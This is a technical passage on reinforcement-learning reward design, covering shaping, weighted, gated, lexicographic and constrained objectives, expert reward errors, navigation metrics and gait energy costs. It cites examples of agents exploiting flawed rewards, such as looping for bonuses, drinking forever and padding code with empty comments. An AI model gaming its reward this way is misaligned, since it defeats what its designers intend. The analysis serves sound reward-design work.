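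Klassen's slides reduce the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move along the row costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If a well-meaning designer adds 3 for every move to the right, then one move right and one move back earn

$$(-1+3) + (-1) = +1.$$

Riding straight to the goal from the far end earns 106, but shuttling back and forth earns more after 107 round trips. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a move to the left has a shaping reward of −3. The round trip then earns $(-1+3)+(-1-3) = -2$, the same as with no bonus.

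Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested such a one-sided bonus in two small grid worlds. A wall crosses one grid and a strip of deadly lava crosses the other, each with a single gap. The agent sees only a small area around itself and learns with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. Reaching the goal earns at most 1, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever would earn a bonus worth about 2.0, even with $\gamma = 0.99$. In 20 training runs with the one-sided bonus, no agent learned the task.

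### What the guarantee leaves open

A potential that preserves the optimal policy may still guide the agent badly while it is learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials in the same worlds, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest open path. In the lava world, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents with the straight-line potential or no shaping, although the weakest of these results only just reached significance at the 0.05 level ($p = 0.0499$). The straight-line potential did no better than no shaping.

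Agents with the straight-line potential also died in the lava more than twice as often during early training. The zero-potential rule may explain this. Death ends the episode, so lava must have a potential of 0. Both potentials start at −1 and rise towards 0 at the goal, so halfway along, stepping into the lava gives an immediate shaping reward of about +0.5, whereas the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. The shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the better policy. But an agent that is still choosing actions almost at random may follow the immediate reward for a while.

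Some agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops in the wall world when they could see only a five-by-five area. The cause remains unclear. The positive reward for standing still, shown in the table above, seemed a likely cause, but the loops persisted when Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty instead.

### Subgoals and the shortest path

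Many designers reward subgoals, such as picking up a key, without using the potential form. Each subgoal can be reached only once per episode, so the agent can't collect bonuses by circling, as the bicycle did. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions under which such bonuses preserve the shortest path. The analysis uses a discount factor below 1, so a terminal reward alone favours short paths.

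They measure the work of learning in sweeps of value iteration, each of which recomputes the value of every state from the values of its neighbours. All values start at zero, and the effect of a reward spreads one step per sweep. If the goal is eight steps from the start, the start's value stays at zero until the eighth sweep. In one of their examples, two subgoals divide the path to the goal into stretches of at most three steps. After three sweeps, the agent can find its way from each subgoal to the next and on to the goal.

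If every route to the goal passes through the same subgoals in the same order, the agent still learns the shortest path. All successful runs collect the same bonuses, but a faster run collects them sooner, when they are discounted less. Without discounting, slow and fast runs would again earn the same total. If different routes pass through different subgoals, the bonuses still speed up learning, but the agent may prefer a longer route that collects more of them.

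Zhai and colleagues tested this in a nine-by-nine grid with three routes to the goal, each closed off by locked doors. The agent earned a reward of 2 for each key it picked up and each door it opened. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors. The researchers trained Q-learning agents with $\gamma = 0.9$ and compared two terminal rewards, with 100 independent trials for each.

| Training episodes | Steps to goal, terminal reward 10 | Steps to goal, terminal reward 1,000 |
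|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 350 | 22.7 | 20.9 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

By episode 150, at least 99 of the 100 agents in each group reached the goal. The discount explains the gap in path length. Taking 24 steps instead of 12 reduces the value of a terminal reward of 10 by about 2.3, which the bonuses for extra keys and doors can offset. With a terminal reward of 1,000, the loss is about 225, far more than the 8 or so points the longer route adds in bonuses. Even then, the agents needed some 1,500 episodes to abandon the longer routes they had learned first.

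The potential form would avoid the conflict. If the potential were 2 for each key collected and door opened so far, and zero at the goal, the agent would get an immediate reward at every key but lose all of it by the end. The 12-step route would then still be the best with a terminal reward of 10. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, acknowledges that its rewards aren't guaranteed to leave the best route unchanged, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which path an agent prefers.

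Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly are more dangerous. Zhai and colleagues trained agents on a small game of Pacman, in which the player must eat all the food before a ghost catches it. With rewards only for winning and losing, agents won 0.6% of games after 1,000 training episodes. A reward of 1 for each piece of food raised this to 78.0%. When the agents also received 1 for each move they survived, they won 2.5% of games after 1,000 episodes and 12.9% after 2,500, because they concentrated on dodging the ghost and neglected the food.

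### Rewarding distance at every step

A designer can base the reward on the agent's distance from its target at every step, instead of giving bonuses at a few subgoals. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested two such rewards on a 41-by-41 grid without inner walls. The agent had to visit one object, or two or three in a fixed order. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages that tracks which objects the agent has visited and determines the reward at each stage.

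In one version, the agent earns a fixed $r$ whenever it gets closer to a target and a larger $R$ when it arrives. Levina and colleagues consider an awkward map with two equally acceptable targets in opposite corners, where every move brings the agent closer to one or the other. It can therefore earn $r$ for ever without arriving, which is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$. The shortest path is best only if

$$r < R\,(1-\gamma).$$

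For $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bonus $r$ must be below 0.1. With a single target, the limit rises to about 0.21 because the agent earns $r$ only on every second step of a back-and-forth walk. Both limits shrink to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so without a discount no positive bonus of this kind is small enough. In the experiments, $r = 0.1$ and $R = 1000$ satisfied the condition by a wide margin, and the agents found the shortest paths.

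In the other version, the agent's reward after every move is minus its distance from the current target. This reward is not potential-based, because it depends on the distance itself rather than the change in distance. With one object to visit, the agents found the shortest path, as Levina and colleagues had proved they would. With two or three objects, they settled on worse behaviour, and found the shortest paths only after the terminal reward rose from 0 to 10,000 for two objects and to 100,000 for three.

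Levina and colleagues leave the reason for future work, but a likely one is that reaching the first object makes the penalties worse. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent is one step from object A, with object B another 20 steps beyond. If the agent moves back and forth beside A forever, its distance alternates between 2 and 1, and the discounted penalties add up to about 15. If it visits A, its target becomes B, and the discounted penalties on the way there add up to about 101. Without a terminal reward, the agent does better by never touching A. A terminal reward would have to exceed about 700 to make visiting both objects the better choice. If B were 40 steps beyond A, the reward would have to exceed about 17,000, because each extra step discounts it further.

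Those figures depend on the assumed discount and distances, but they show how a bonus meant to guide the agent can force the designer to keep raising the terminal reward for harder tasks. The original reward machines gave the agent a reward of 1 for completing the task and used a potential to guide it. They led to shortest paths in all the tasks, though learning took longer.

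## Adding the missing quality: weights, priorities and constraints

Potential-based shaping can't make an agent prefer a better win, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A designer who cares about an omitted quality has to add it to the objective and decide how much success to give up for it.

### What a weight allows

The simplest method is a weighted sum. Let $W$ be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and score the quality $q$ of each episode between 0 and 1. The agent then maximises the expected value of

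$$U = 0.9\,W + 0.1\,q.$$

Suppose policy A wins with probability $p_A$ and has average quality $q_A$, and policy B has $p_B$ and $q_B$. The agent prefers B when

$$0.9\,p_B + 0.1\,q_B > 0.9\,p_A + 0.1\,q_A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_A - p_B < \frac{q_B-q_A}{9}.$$

The two qualities can differ by at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most 1/9. An agent that maximises $U$ therefore gives up at most 0.111 of win probability for quality. If A always wins but has the worst possible quality, B has to win at least 88.9% of the time to replace it, even with perfect quality.

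With a weight of $w$ on quality and $1-w$ on winning, the largest sacrifice is $\delta = w/(1-w)$. A designer can start from the sacrifice and solve for the weight:

$$w = \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

A designer who will accept a loss of one percentage point in the win rate needs a weight of about 0.0099, and one who will accept five points needs 0.048. Maximising $W + \delta q$ is simpler and ranks policies the same way.

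The bound covers the whole episode, regardless of the number of moves, but it holds only if quality has a fixed range. This is why Pachi and KataGo flatten the score term for large margins.

A small weight also brings back the problem of noise. At $w = 0.0099$, an improvement of 0.1 in quality raises $U$ by only 0.001, which is no more than the value network's typical error in the earlier Go example, so a designer who accepts only a tiny sacrifice may get no improvement in quality.

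### Paying for quality only after success

The weighted sum also rewards quality in lost games, which is a mistake if the quality is speed. Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps and $q = 1 - T/100$, where $T$ is the number of steps taken. The table compares the sum above with a success-gated bonus, which multiplies the quality term by $W$ so that only wins earn the bonus.

| Behaviour | Chance of winning | Steps | Ungated | Gated |
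|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win quickly | 100% | 20 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Win slowly | 100% | 100 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Play on from a bad position | 5% | 100 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Lose at once | 0% | 1 | 0.099 | 0 |

Both versions reward quick wins equally. But under the ungated bonus, an agent in a bad position does better by losing at once than by playing on, unless its chance of winning in 100 steps exceeds 11%. Under the gated bonus, losing quickly earns nothing, so playing on is worthwhile if the agent has any chance of winning.

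Gating also changes how much of its chance of winning the agent will give up for a higher $q$. The gated reward is $W(0.9 + 0.1q)$, so a win is worth between 0.9 and 1. The agent will therefore give up at most a tenth of whatever chance it has, such as going from 100% to 90%, or from 10% to 9%. Under the ungated sum, an agent with a 10% chance might give up all of it.

Some qualities matter in failed runs too. If a delivery robot is penalized for collisions only when it delivers the parcel, it has no reason to avoid them once the delivery has failed. Gating therefore suits qualities that make a success better, such as speed or a large margin, but designers should penalize damage in every run. An agent that hardly ever succeeds also learns almost nothing from a gated bonus, so designers often combine the bonus with partial credit for progress.

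### A composite reward for a language-model agent

Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, combined these methods to train language models on tasks that span several simulated services. In one example, the agent books a flight and a hotel, and then reserves a restaurant that fits the arrival time and the hotel's location. Programs check the outcome. For most of the reinforcement learning tasks, three or more services are involved. The terminal reward is

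$$R = 0.85(P_T-P_0) - 0.20(V_T-V_0) - 0.01\,n + 0.10\,I_F + 0.05\,I_F I_D\,e.$$

| Term | Behaviour it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| $0.85(P_T-P_0)$ | Raising the weighted share of task checks passed, even if the task remains unfinished |
| $-0.20(V_T-V_0)$ | Breaking conditions that should hold throughout the task |
| $-0.01\,n$ | Making invalid actions, of which there are $n$ |
| $0.10\,I_F$ | Passing every execution check and giving a valid final answer |
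| $0.05\,I_F I_D\,e$ | Finishing in few turns, provided that everything passed and the agent followed the rules for finding tools |

On tasks with three or more services, the efficiency score $e$ is 1 for runs of up to 30 turns and falls steadily to 0 at 40. Each turn saved in that range adds 0.005 to the reward, so one invalid action lowers the reward as much as two extra turns. Saving turns below 30 adds nothing, so the agent has no reason to cut corners to finish even faster.

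If no checks pass at the start, a perfect quick run earns 1.00 and a perfect slow one 0.95. The speed bonus looks tiny, but the partial credit makes it more influential than it seems. Suppose failed runs still pass 80% of the checks and earn 0.68. A quick method that succeeds with probability $p$ then matches a slow method that always succeeds when

$$p + 0.68(1-p) = 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 0.84.$$

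The agent would accept a success rate up to 16 percentage points lower in return for the speed bonus. If failed runs earned nothing, it would accept a drop of at most 5 points. Partial credit makes learning easier, but it also reduces how much reward the agent loses by failing, so a designer has to use the whole reward to calculate how much success the agent would trade for speed.

The training algorithm can magnify the bonus further because it scores each attempt relative to its group, as DeepSeek-R1's does. Each group here has eight attempts. If four are perfect and quick and four are perfect but slow, the slow ones get a weight of about −1, the same weight that failed attempts get in a group where half succeed and half fail. Yu and colleagues report no training runs with individual terms removed, so the model's improved benchmark scores don't show which terms helped.

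The penalty for broken conditions is also a compromise. Breaking all of them lowers the reward by 0.20, about as much as failing 24% of the checks. A designer who considers some conditions more important than any amount of progress needs a different method.

### Success first, quality second

If winning has strict priority over quality, the designer doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between them. The agent first maximises its chance of winning and uses quality only to choose among policies that win equally often. This is called a lexicographic objective, because dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match.

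Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give learning algorithms for such objectives. In the simplest one, the agent keeps a separate table of action values for each objective. To choose an action, it

1. finds the actions whose value for the first objective is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best,
2. keeps only those actions and compares their values for the second objective in the same way,
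3. picks at random among the actions that remain.

In the press-or-wait example, both actions are worth 1 for winning. If the second objective is −1 per step, pressing is worth −1 and waiting once before pressing is worth −2, so the agent presses. The learning rule for the second objective considers only future actions that pass the first filter, so the values it learns are for an agent that keeps respecting the first objective.

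The tolerance has to be above zero because learned estimates, like Leela's, almost never tie exactly. Suppose two moves both win with probability 0.99, but the agent's estimates are 0.9903 and 0.9898. Without a tolerance, the agent picks the first move even if the other is much better on the second objective, so it behaves as if it had only the terminal reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their method finds a lexicographically optimal policy in problems with finitely many states and actions, if the agent tries everything often enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gaps between action values. (Presumably this refers to the gaps between values that differ, since a tie has a gap of zero.) They acknowledge that a designer generally can't know these gaps in advance. For any other tolerance, they prove that the agent's eventual loss on the first objective is at most

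$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma},$$

because it may give up $\tau$ again at every step. A tolerance of 0.001 therefore permits a loss of up to 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the limit is 1, which is no protection if a win is worth 1.

This makes the tolerance hard to choose in long games. If each estimate has a random error of about 0.001, a tolerance of 0.003 keeps both of two equally good moves available about 97% of the time. But the agent could then give up 0.003 of win probability on every move, or 0.3 over 100 moves in the worst case. The weighted sum avoids this problem because its bound applies to the whole game.

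In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues put safety first and the task second. One environment is a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moves in a random direction 10% of the time. The version of their method closest to the one above was the safest algorithm tested, but it earned no reward for reaching the goal. Two other versions, which adjust action probabilities directly, were less safe and earned the most reward. Under strict priority, an agent that won't accept even a small extra risk may have to give up the second objective entirely, as the first result illustrates.

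The opposite happened at a simulated road junction. None of the algorithms learned to collide less often than a random driver, but they still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but it is worrying for a designer who put safety first, because rising reward could hide the failure of the main objective.

### Constraints with an adjustable penalty

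A designer may find it easier to name an acceptable level than a price. For example, the robot should succeed as often as possible while averaging at most 55 steps. Such a problem is a constrained one, and the usual way to solve it is to combine the reward and the limits in a single function, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\big(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\big).$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the main task, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is its expected cost of type $k$, and $d_k$ is the limit on that cost. The multiplier $\lambda_k$, which can't be negative, is the price of the cost. Training changes the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$, and updates each multiplier by

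$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

The earlier robot had a choice between route A, with 95% success in 10 steps, and route B, with 99% success in 100 steps. With a limit of 55 steps on average, the multiplier acts as a penalty per step that the algorithm adjusts. When the penalty is below 0.00044, the robot takes B and exceeds the limit, so the algorithm raises the penalty. Above 0.00044, the robot takes A and the algorithm lowers it. The best solution is to take each route half the time, which gives 97% success and exactly 55 steps on average. Half of the runs still take 100 steps, so a designer who needs every run to be short has to limit the steps in each run instead of the average.

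Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this method on video game agents. They first tried fixed penalties on an agent that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping enough energy 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

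| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well |

Small penalties had little effect, and large ones distracted the agent from the goal. For the constrained version, Roy and colleagues counted the steps on which the unwanted behaviour occurred. The designer can then set the limit as a share of the time, such as 1% in lava, without having to guess a sensible number.

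The method worked when Roy and colleagues imposed each of five requirements separately, but failed when they imposed all five at once. The agent met every requirement but never learned to reach the goal. This is the reverse of omission, because the added requirements kept the agent from learning the original task. Roy and colleagues then added success in 99% of episodes as another constraint, and the agent learned both the task and the required behaviour. It learned fastest when the multiplier for success could also increase the weight of the main reward, which included small rewards for getting closer to the goal.

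Roy and colleagues also had to stop the multipliers from growing without limit. In one test, they imposed an impossible requirement, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps. The ordinary multiplier kept rising until the agent's performance collapsed. They prevented this by scaling the multipliers and the weight of the main reward so that together they always add up to 1.

These experiments make a good case for adjustable penalties when there are several requirements, though the comparison isn't quite even. The fixed-penalty agents trained for 3 million steps each and the agents with five constraints for 10 million, so some fixed penalties might have worked with longer training. Still, the search for fixed penalties with three requirements used about a billion steps in total and found none that worked. In a larger world with uneven ground and buildings, the constrained agent met four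 requirements and reached its goal after up to 50 million steps.

Researchers have also added constraints to the kind of algorithm used to train language models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which cites Roy and colleagues, combines constraints with the group comparisons used to train DeepSeek-R1.

### How experts get rewards wrong

All these methods require the designer to write down what matters, and experts often fail at this even in tiny problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for an agent on a small grid. The agent's task is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Participants chose four reward values,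 one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

For 53% of participants, the best policy under their reward was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. These numbers rank the states sensibly, but the agent could collect 0.3 on every step by staying at the water, so its best policy was to drink forever.

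The interviews suggest this happened because most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The same mistake is easy to make when adding an omitted quality, since even a small bonus per step for smooth driving can let the agent earn more reward by never arriving.

Trial and error also produced rewards that worked only in the setting where people had tested them. Booth and colleagues tested participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of the algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned the task from them. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation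 of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. So a designer who tunes a bonus at one discount factor has little reason to expect it to work at another.

The study used one artificial task, and most participants were students who had an hour to complete it, so its percentages may not apply to professional projects. But published rewards for self-driving cars have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compares a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked, and finds that seven of the nine rewards that allow the calculation give the crash a higher return. Under all nine, one of which was for a racing game, a car that crashes as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would still do better by driving than by staying parked.

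The paper proposes eight sanity checks, several of which help find omissions before training. A designer can list everything that matters to passengers and other people affected, then look for items missing from the reward. If the reward counts progress but not comfort, nothing in it discourages harsh acceleration. The designer can also take two runs that people would clearly rank, calculate both returns, and check that the better run has the higher return. Calculating the break-even crash rate then tests the weights, much as the 0.111 bound does.

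A reward can pass these checks and still fail when a more capable agent learns from it. Suppose a designer measures the readability of code by counting comments. A weak agent may earn the bonus by writing useful comments, while a stronger one may learn to add hundreds of empty ones. The 0.111 bound doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the loss of measured success, not harm to qualities outside the reward. Experiments with misspecified rewards have found capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changes abruptly and its true performance drops. Designers should therefore repeat the checks when they move to a stronger model.

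### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's reward is incomplete. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants and considers which other rewards could have led the designer to write it.

Suppose a designer tests the maze robot only in mazes with a single corridor and gives it a reward of 1 for escaping. The designer might want any escape or a quick one. If the robot's behavior in those mazes satisfies both wishes equally well, the designer could have written the same reward with either in mind, so the robot can't use the reward to rule out a preference for speed. When the robot later has to choose between a short corridor and a long one, the short corridor is just as good under the first wish and better under the second. A robot that considers both wishes takes the short corridor, even though the written reward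 is 1 either way.

Booth and colleagues' results support this approach. In the grid's easier layouts, 83% of participants' rewards were valid, compared with 47% in the hardest, where food and water lay in opposite corners. A reward may thus be good evidence of what its designer wants only in familiar situations. However, the robot can consider only the wishes its designers have included as possibilities. If nobody has thought of speed, the robot has no reason to prefer the short corridor.

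## Path quality beyond length: navigation, robots and racing

The shortest path isn't always the best one. A guide robot should follow the route its user described, a walking robot should not wear out its motors, and a racing car should not knock its rivals off the track. In each of these tasks, an agent can reach its goal and still take a bad path. A path can be short, faithful to instructions, economical, smooth or considerate, and a measure of one of these qualities may miss the others.

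### Measuring a short path

In 2018 a working group of navigation researchers agreed on a standard measure for short paths. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, call it success weighted by path length (SPL). It is the average, over all test runs, of the following score:

$$\text{score of a run} = \begin{cases} \ell/\max(p,\ell) & \text{if the agent reaches the goal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

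Here $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path and $p$ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that travels 15 metres to its goal when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 10/15, or 0.67. A failed run scores 0 whatever its length, so SPL measures path quality only when the agent succeeds, like a success-gated bonus. The agent must also signal that it has arrived, because passing the goal by accident doesn't count as a success.

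An agent that takes the shortest path but succeeds only half the time has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average directness of the successful runs, which is 1 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second.

Used as a reward, SPL would penalise distance heavily. A 15-metre route that always succeeds would earn the same average reward as a 10-metre route that fails one time in three. That may be acceptable in a measure for comparing agents, but few designers would want a robot to treat the two routes as equally good.

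SPL also has known faults. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that it ignores turning on the spot and is stricter on short routes. A 2-metre detour lowers the score to 0.67 on a 4-metre route but only to 0.95 on a 40-metre one. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest path may not be the fastest, since a robot may have to slow down for a tight turn that a wider path would avoid. It proposes scoring time instead of distance.

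### Learning to navigate from the final result

In *GRIDTOPIX*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared terminal and shaped rewards on three simulated tasks. An agent with a camera had to reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar building, two agents had to carry a piece of furniture to a target, and three footballers had to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. The shaped reward included extra rewards for progress, such as getting closer to the goal. The terminal reward left these out but could keep penalties unrelated to the goal, such as a small deduction for each step.

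The last column of the table shows their remedy for terminal rewards. They first trained an agent in a simplified grid version of the task, where it didn't have to interpret images, then trained the agent with the camera to imitate it. The table shows SPL multiplied by 100.

| Task and measure | Terminal reward | Shaped reward | Terminal reward, learned through a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, SPL | 0.1 | 54.7 | 63.8 |
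| Navigation, success | 0.2% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Furniture moving, success | 0.8% | 58.4% | 24.6% |
| Football, average score | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

The failures in the first column happened mainly because the reward was too rare to learn from. The navigation agent learned to stop on its first step, and the footballers shot straight at the goalkeeper. An agent that almost never succeeds has almost no successful paths to compare, so these results give little evidence about whether a terminal reward produces poor routes.

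The grid agents give a better test, because they did learn from terminal rewards. In navigation, agents trained with the terminal reward reached 94.2% success and an SPL of 78.8, compared with 97.5% and 85.3 for the shaped reward. The average directness of successful runs was therefore about 0.84 with the terminal reward and 0.87 with the shaped one. In furniture moving, directness was higher with the terminal reward, at about 0.34 compared with 0.29, perhaps because the shaped agents also solved harder layouts. So the shaped reward did not consistently lead to more direct paths, which is unsurprising because rewards for progress largely cancel over an episode, much as they do in potential-based shaping.

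### When the shortest path is wrong

SPL can even favour the wrong behaviour if the user has asked for a particular route. In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) studied agents that follow written directions through photographs of real buildings. In the standard dataset, Room-to-Room, every described route was also the shortest one, so an agent could ignore most of the directions and still appear to follow them. The researchers joined pairs of these routes into longer, winding ones to create Room-for-Room. In buildings not seen during training, its reference routes average 20.2 metres, while the shortest path to the goal averages 10.1.

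To measure fidelity, they introduced coverage weighted by length score (CLS). For a reference route $R$ and an agent's path $P$, the coverage is

$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(r,P)}{d_{\text{th}}}\right)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of points on the reference route, $d(r,P)$ is the distance from point $r$ to the nearest point on the agent's path, and $d_{\text{th}}$ is the distance within which the agent counts as having reached its goal. Multiplying the coverage by the length of the reference route gives an expected length $E$. If the agent travelled a distance $L$, then

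$$\text{CLS} = \text{PC}\times\frac{E}{E+|E-L|}.$$

Suppose the directions describe three sides of a square with 6-metre sides, and the agent instead walks straight along the fourth. The reference route has four points, one at each corner. The agent passes through two of them and stays 6 metres from the others. With a threshold of 3 metres, the coverage is

$$\frac{1+e^{-2}+e^{-2}+1}{4} \approx 0.57.$$

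The expected length is 0.57 × 18, or about 10.2 metres, and the agent walked 6 metres, so its CLS is about 0.40. An agent that follows the directions exactly has a CLS of 1, but its SPL is 0.33, compared with 1 for the shortcut.

Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues compared two rewards for training the same kind of agent. The goal reward gave the agent credit for every metre of progress towards the goal, plus 1 for stopping near it. The fidelity reward was zero until the end, when the agent received 1 for stopping near the goal plus the CLS of the whole route. The table shows the results in unseen buildings, with all scores out of 100.

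| Measure on Room-for-Room | Goal reward | Fidelity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 28.6 | 26.1 |
| SPL | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| CLS | 20.4 | 34.6 |
| CLS with only the end of the directions | 20.4 | 25.3 |
| CLS with no directions | 17.4 | 23.0 |

The goal-rewarded agent did just as well on CLS when given only the last five words or punctuation marks of the directions. Its score was slightly below the 22.3 of an agent that moved at random. The fidelity-rewarded agent lost 11.6 points without the directions, so it had learned to use them. A designer who looked only at success and SPL would have picked the goal-rewarded agent.

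The fidelity reward worked even though the agent received it only at the end, because the final score depended on the route. Also rewarding the agent for improving its CLS along the way made no noticeable difference. Both agents had first learned to imitate correct routes, which is probably why they didn't struggle with a rare reward as the navigation agents in *GRIDTOPIX* did.

Part of the gain may be specific to CLS, because the agent was trained on the same formula used to evaluate it. *Evolving Graphical Planner* (2020) gives the same two agents' scores on another fidelity measure, normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which matches the points of two routes in order. CLS ignores order, so an agent that walks round a loop in the wrong direction can still get full marks. The fidelity reward raised nDTW only from 26.9 to 30.4, and a version of nDTW that counts only successful runs rose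 from 11.4 to 12.6. According to *BabyWalk* (2020), this version agrees best with human preferences, so the improvement people would notice may be smaller than the gain in CLS.

### Navigation measures in 2025 and 2026

SPL is still usually the main metric. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) treats it as the principal measure even for agents that follow directions, and *SmallPlan* (2025) uses it to test route planning by small language models. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric. The survey also lists the oracle success rate, which counts a run as successful if the agent comes near the goal at any point. If this rate is much higher than the ordinary success rate, the agent often finds the goal but doesn't stop there, so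 a designer can work on stopping instead of route-finding.

*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) describes a way to teach fidelity without adding it to the reward. The method generates directions to fit a path that an agent has already walked, then trains the agent on the path and directions as if they were a correct example. Because the generated directions can be inaccurate, the method weights each example by how well they match what the agent saw. One poorly matched example got a weight of 0.22. The method can use paths that missed the original goal, but it depends on a reliable score for the match.

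### Odd gaits and the cost of energy

A walking robot can follow the right route at the right speed and still move badly. Suppose a designer rewards a four-legged robot only for moving forward at a set speed. Long strides and rapid foot-tapping earn the same reward if both produce that speed, so the robot may settle on whichever it discovers first.

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, added a cost for energy. At each step, their robot received

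$$r = -20\,|v_x-v^*| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,P + 20\,v^*$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed, $v^*$ the target speed, $v_y$ the sideways speed and $\omega$ the turning rate. $P$ is the mechanical power of the 12 motors, calculated by multiplying each motor's torque by its joint's speed. The last term is a bonus for staying upright.

Without the bonus, the robot could do better by falling over, as with a high step cost. With it, standing still earns $-20v^*+20v^*=0$, while walking straight at the target speed on $E$ joules per metre earns $v^*(20-0.04E)$. Walking is therefore better if it uses less than 500 joules per metre. If the designer made the energy penalty ten times larger, this limit would fall to 50 joules per metre, and the robot would do better to stand still than to use a gait that exceeded it.

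Fu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of three speeds. The robot learned to walk at the lowest speed, trot at the middle speed, and bounce at the highest. When bouncing, it had all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The table compares the robot's energy use in simulation under these controllers with its energy use under a conventional controller that had a preset gait for each speed.

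| Target speed | Gait | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The conventional controller did not try to save energy, so this comparison favors the learned one. Comparing training with and without the energy term is a better test. All the controllers trained without it tapped their feet at high frequency, which wasted energy and could have burned out the motors of a real robot. One of the simulated robots fell off the terrain after four seconds. Adding the energy term also improved measures of foot slip, joint speed and sudden changes in torque, although the reward included none of them.

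The energy penalty alone was not enough. When Fu and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground instead of slightly uneven ground, all ten attempts produced tilted, unstable gaits. A single controller for all speeds also failed at first, because it trotted at high speed even though bouncing would have used less energy. Fu and colleagues corrected this by having the controller imitate the three specialised controllers early in training. The reward already favoured economical movement in both cases, so the failures came from what the robot could learn under those conditions.

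### Learning a style from recorded motion

An energy cost helps only if the movement that the designer wants is also economical. An animator who wants a character to creep or walk like a zombie can't get that from a lower energy bill. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, let the designer supply recordings of the desired style instead of a formula. The reward at each step is

$$r = 0.5\,r^G + 0.5\,r^S$$

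where $r^G$ is a simple reward for the task, such as reaching a place, and $r^S$ is a learned reward for style.

A neural network called the discriminator provides the style reward. It looks at two successive moments of a movement and learns to output 1 if they come from the recordings and −1 if they come from the character. If its output is $D$, the style reward is

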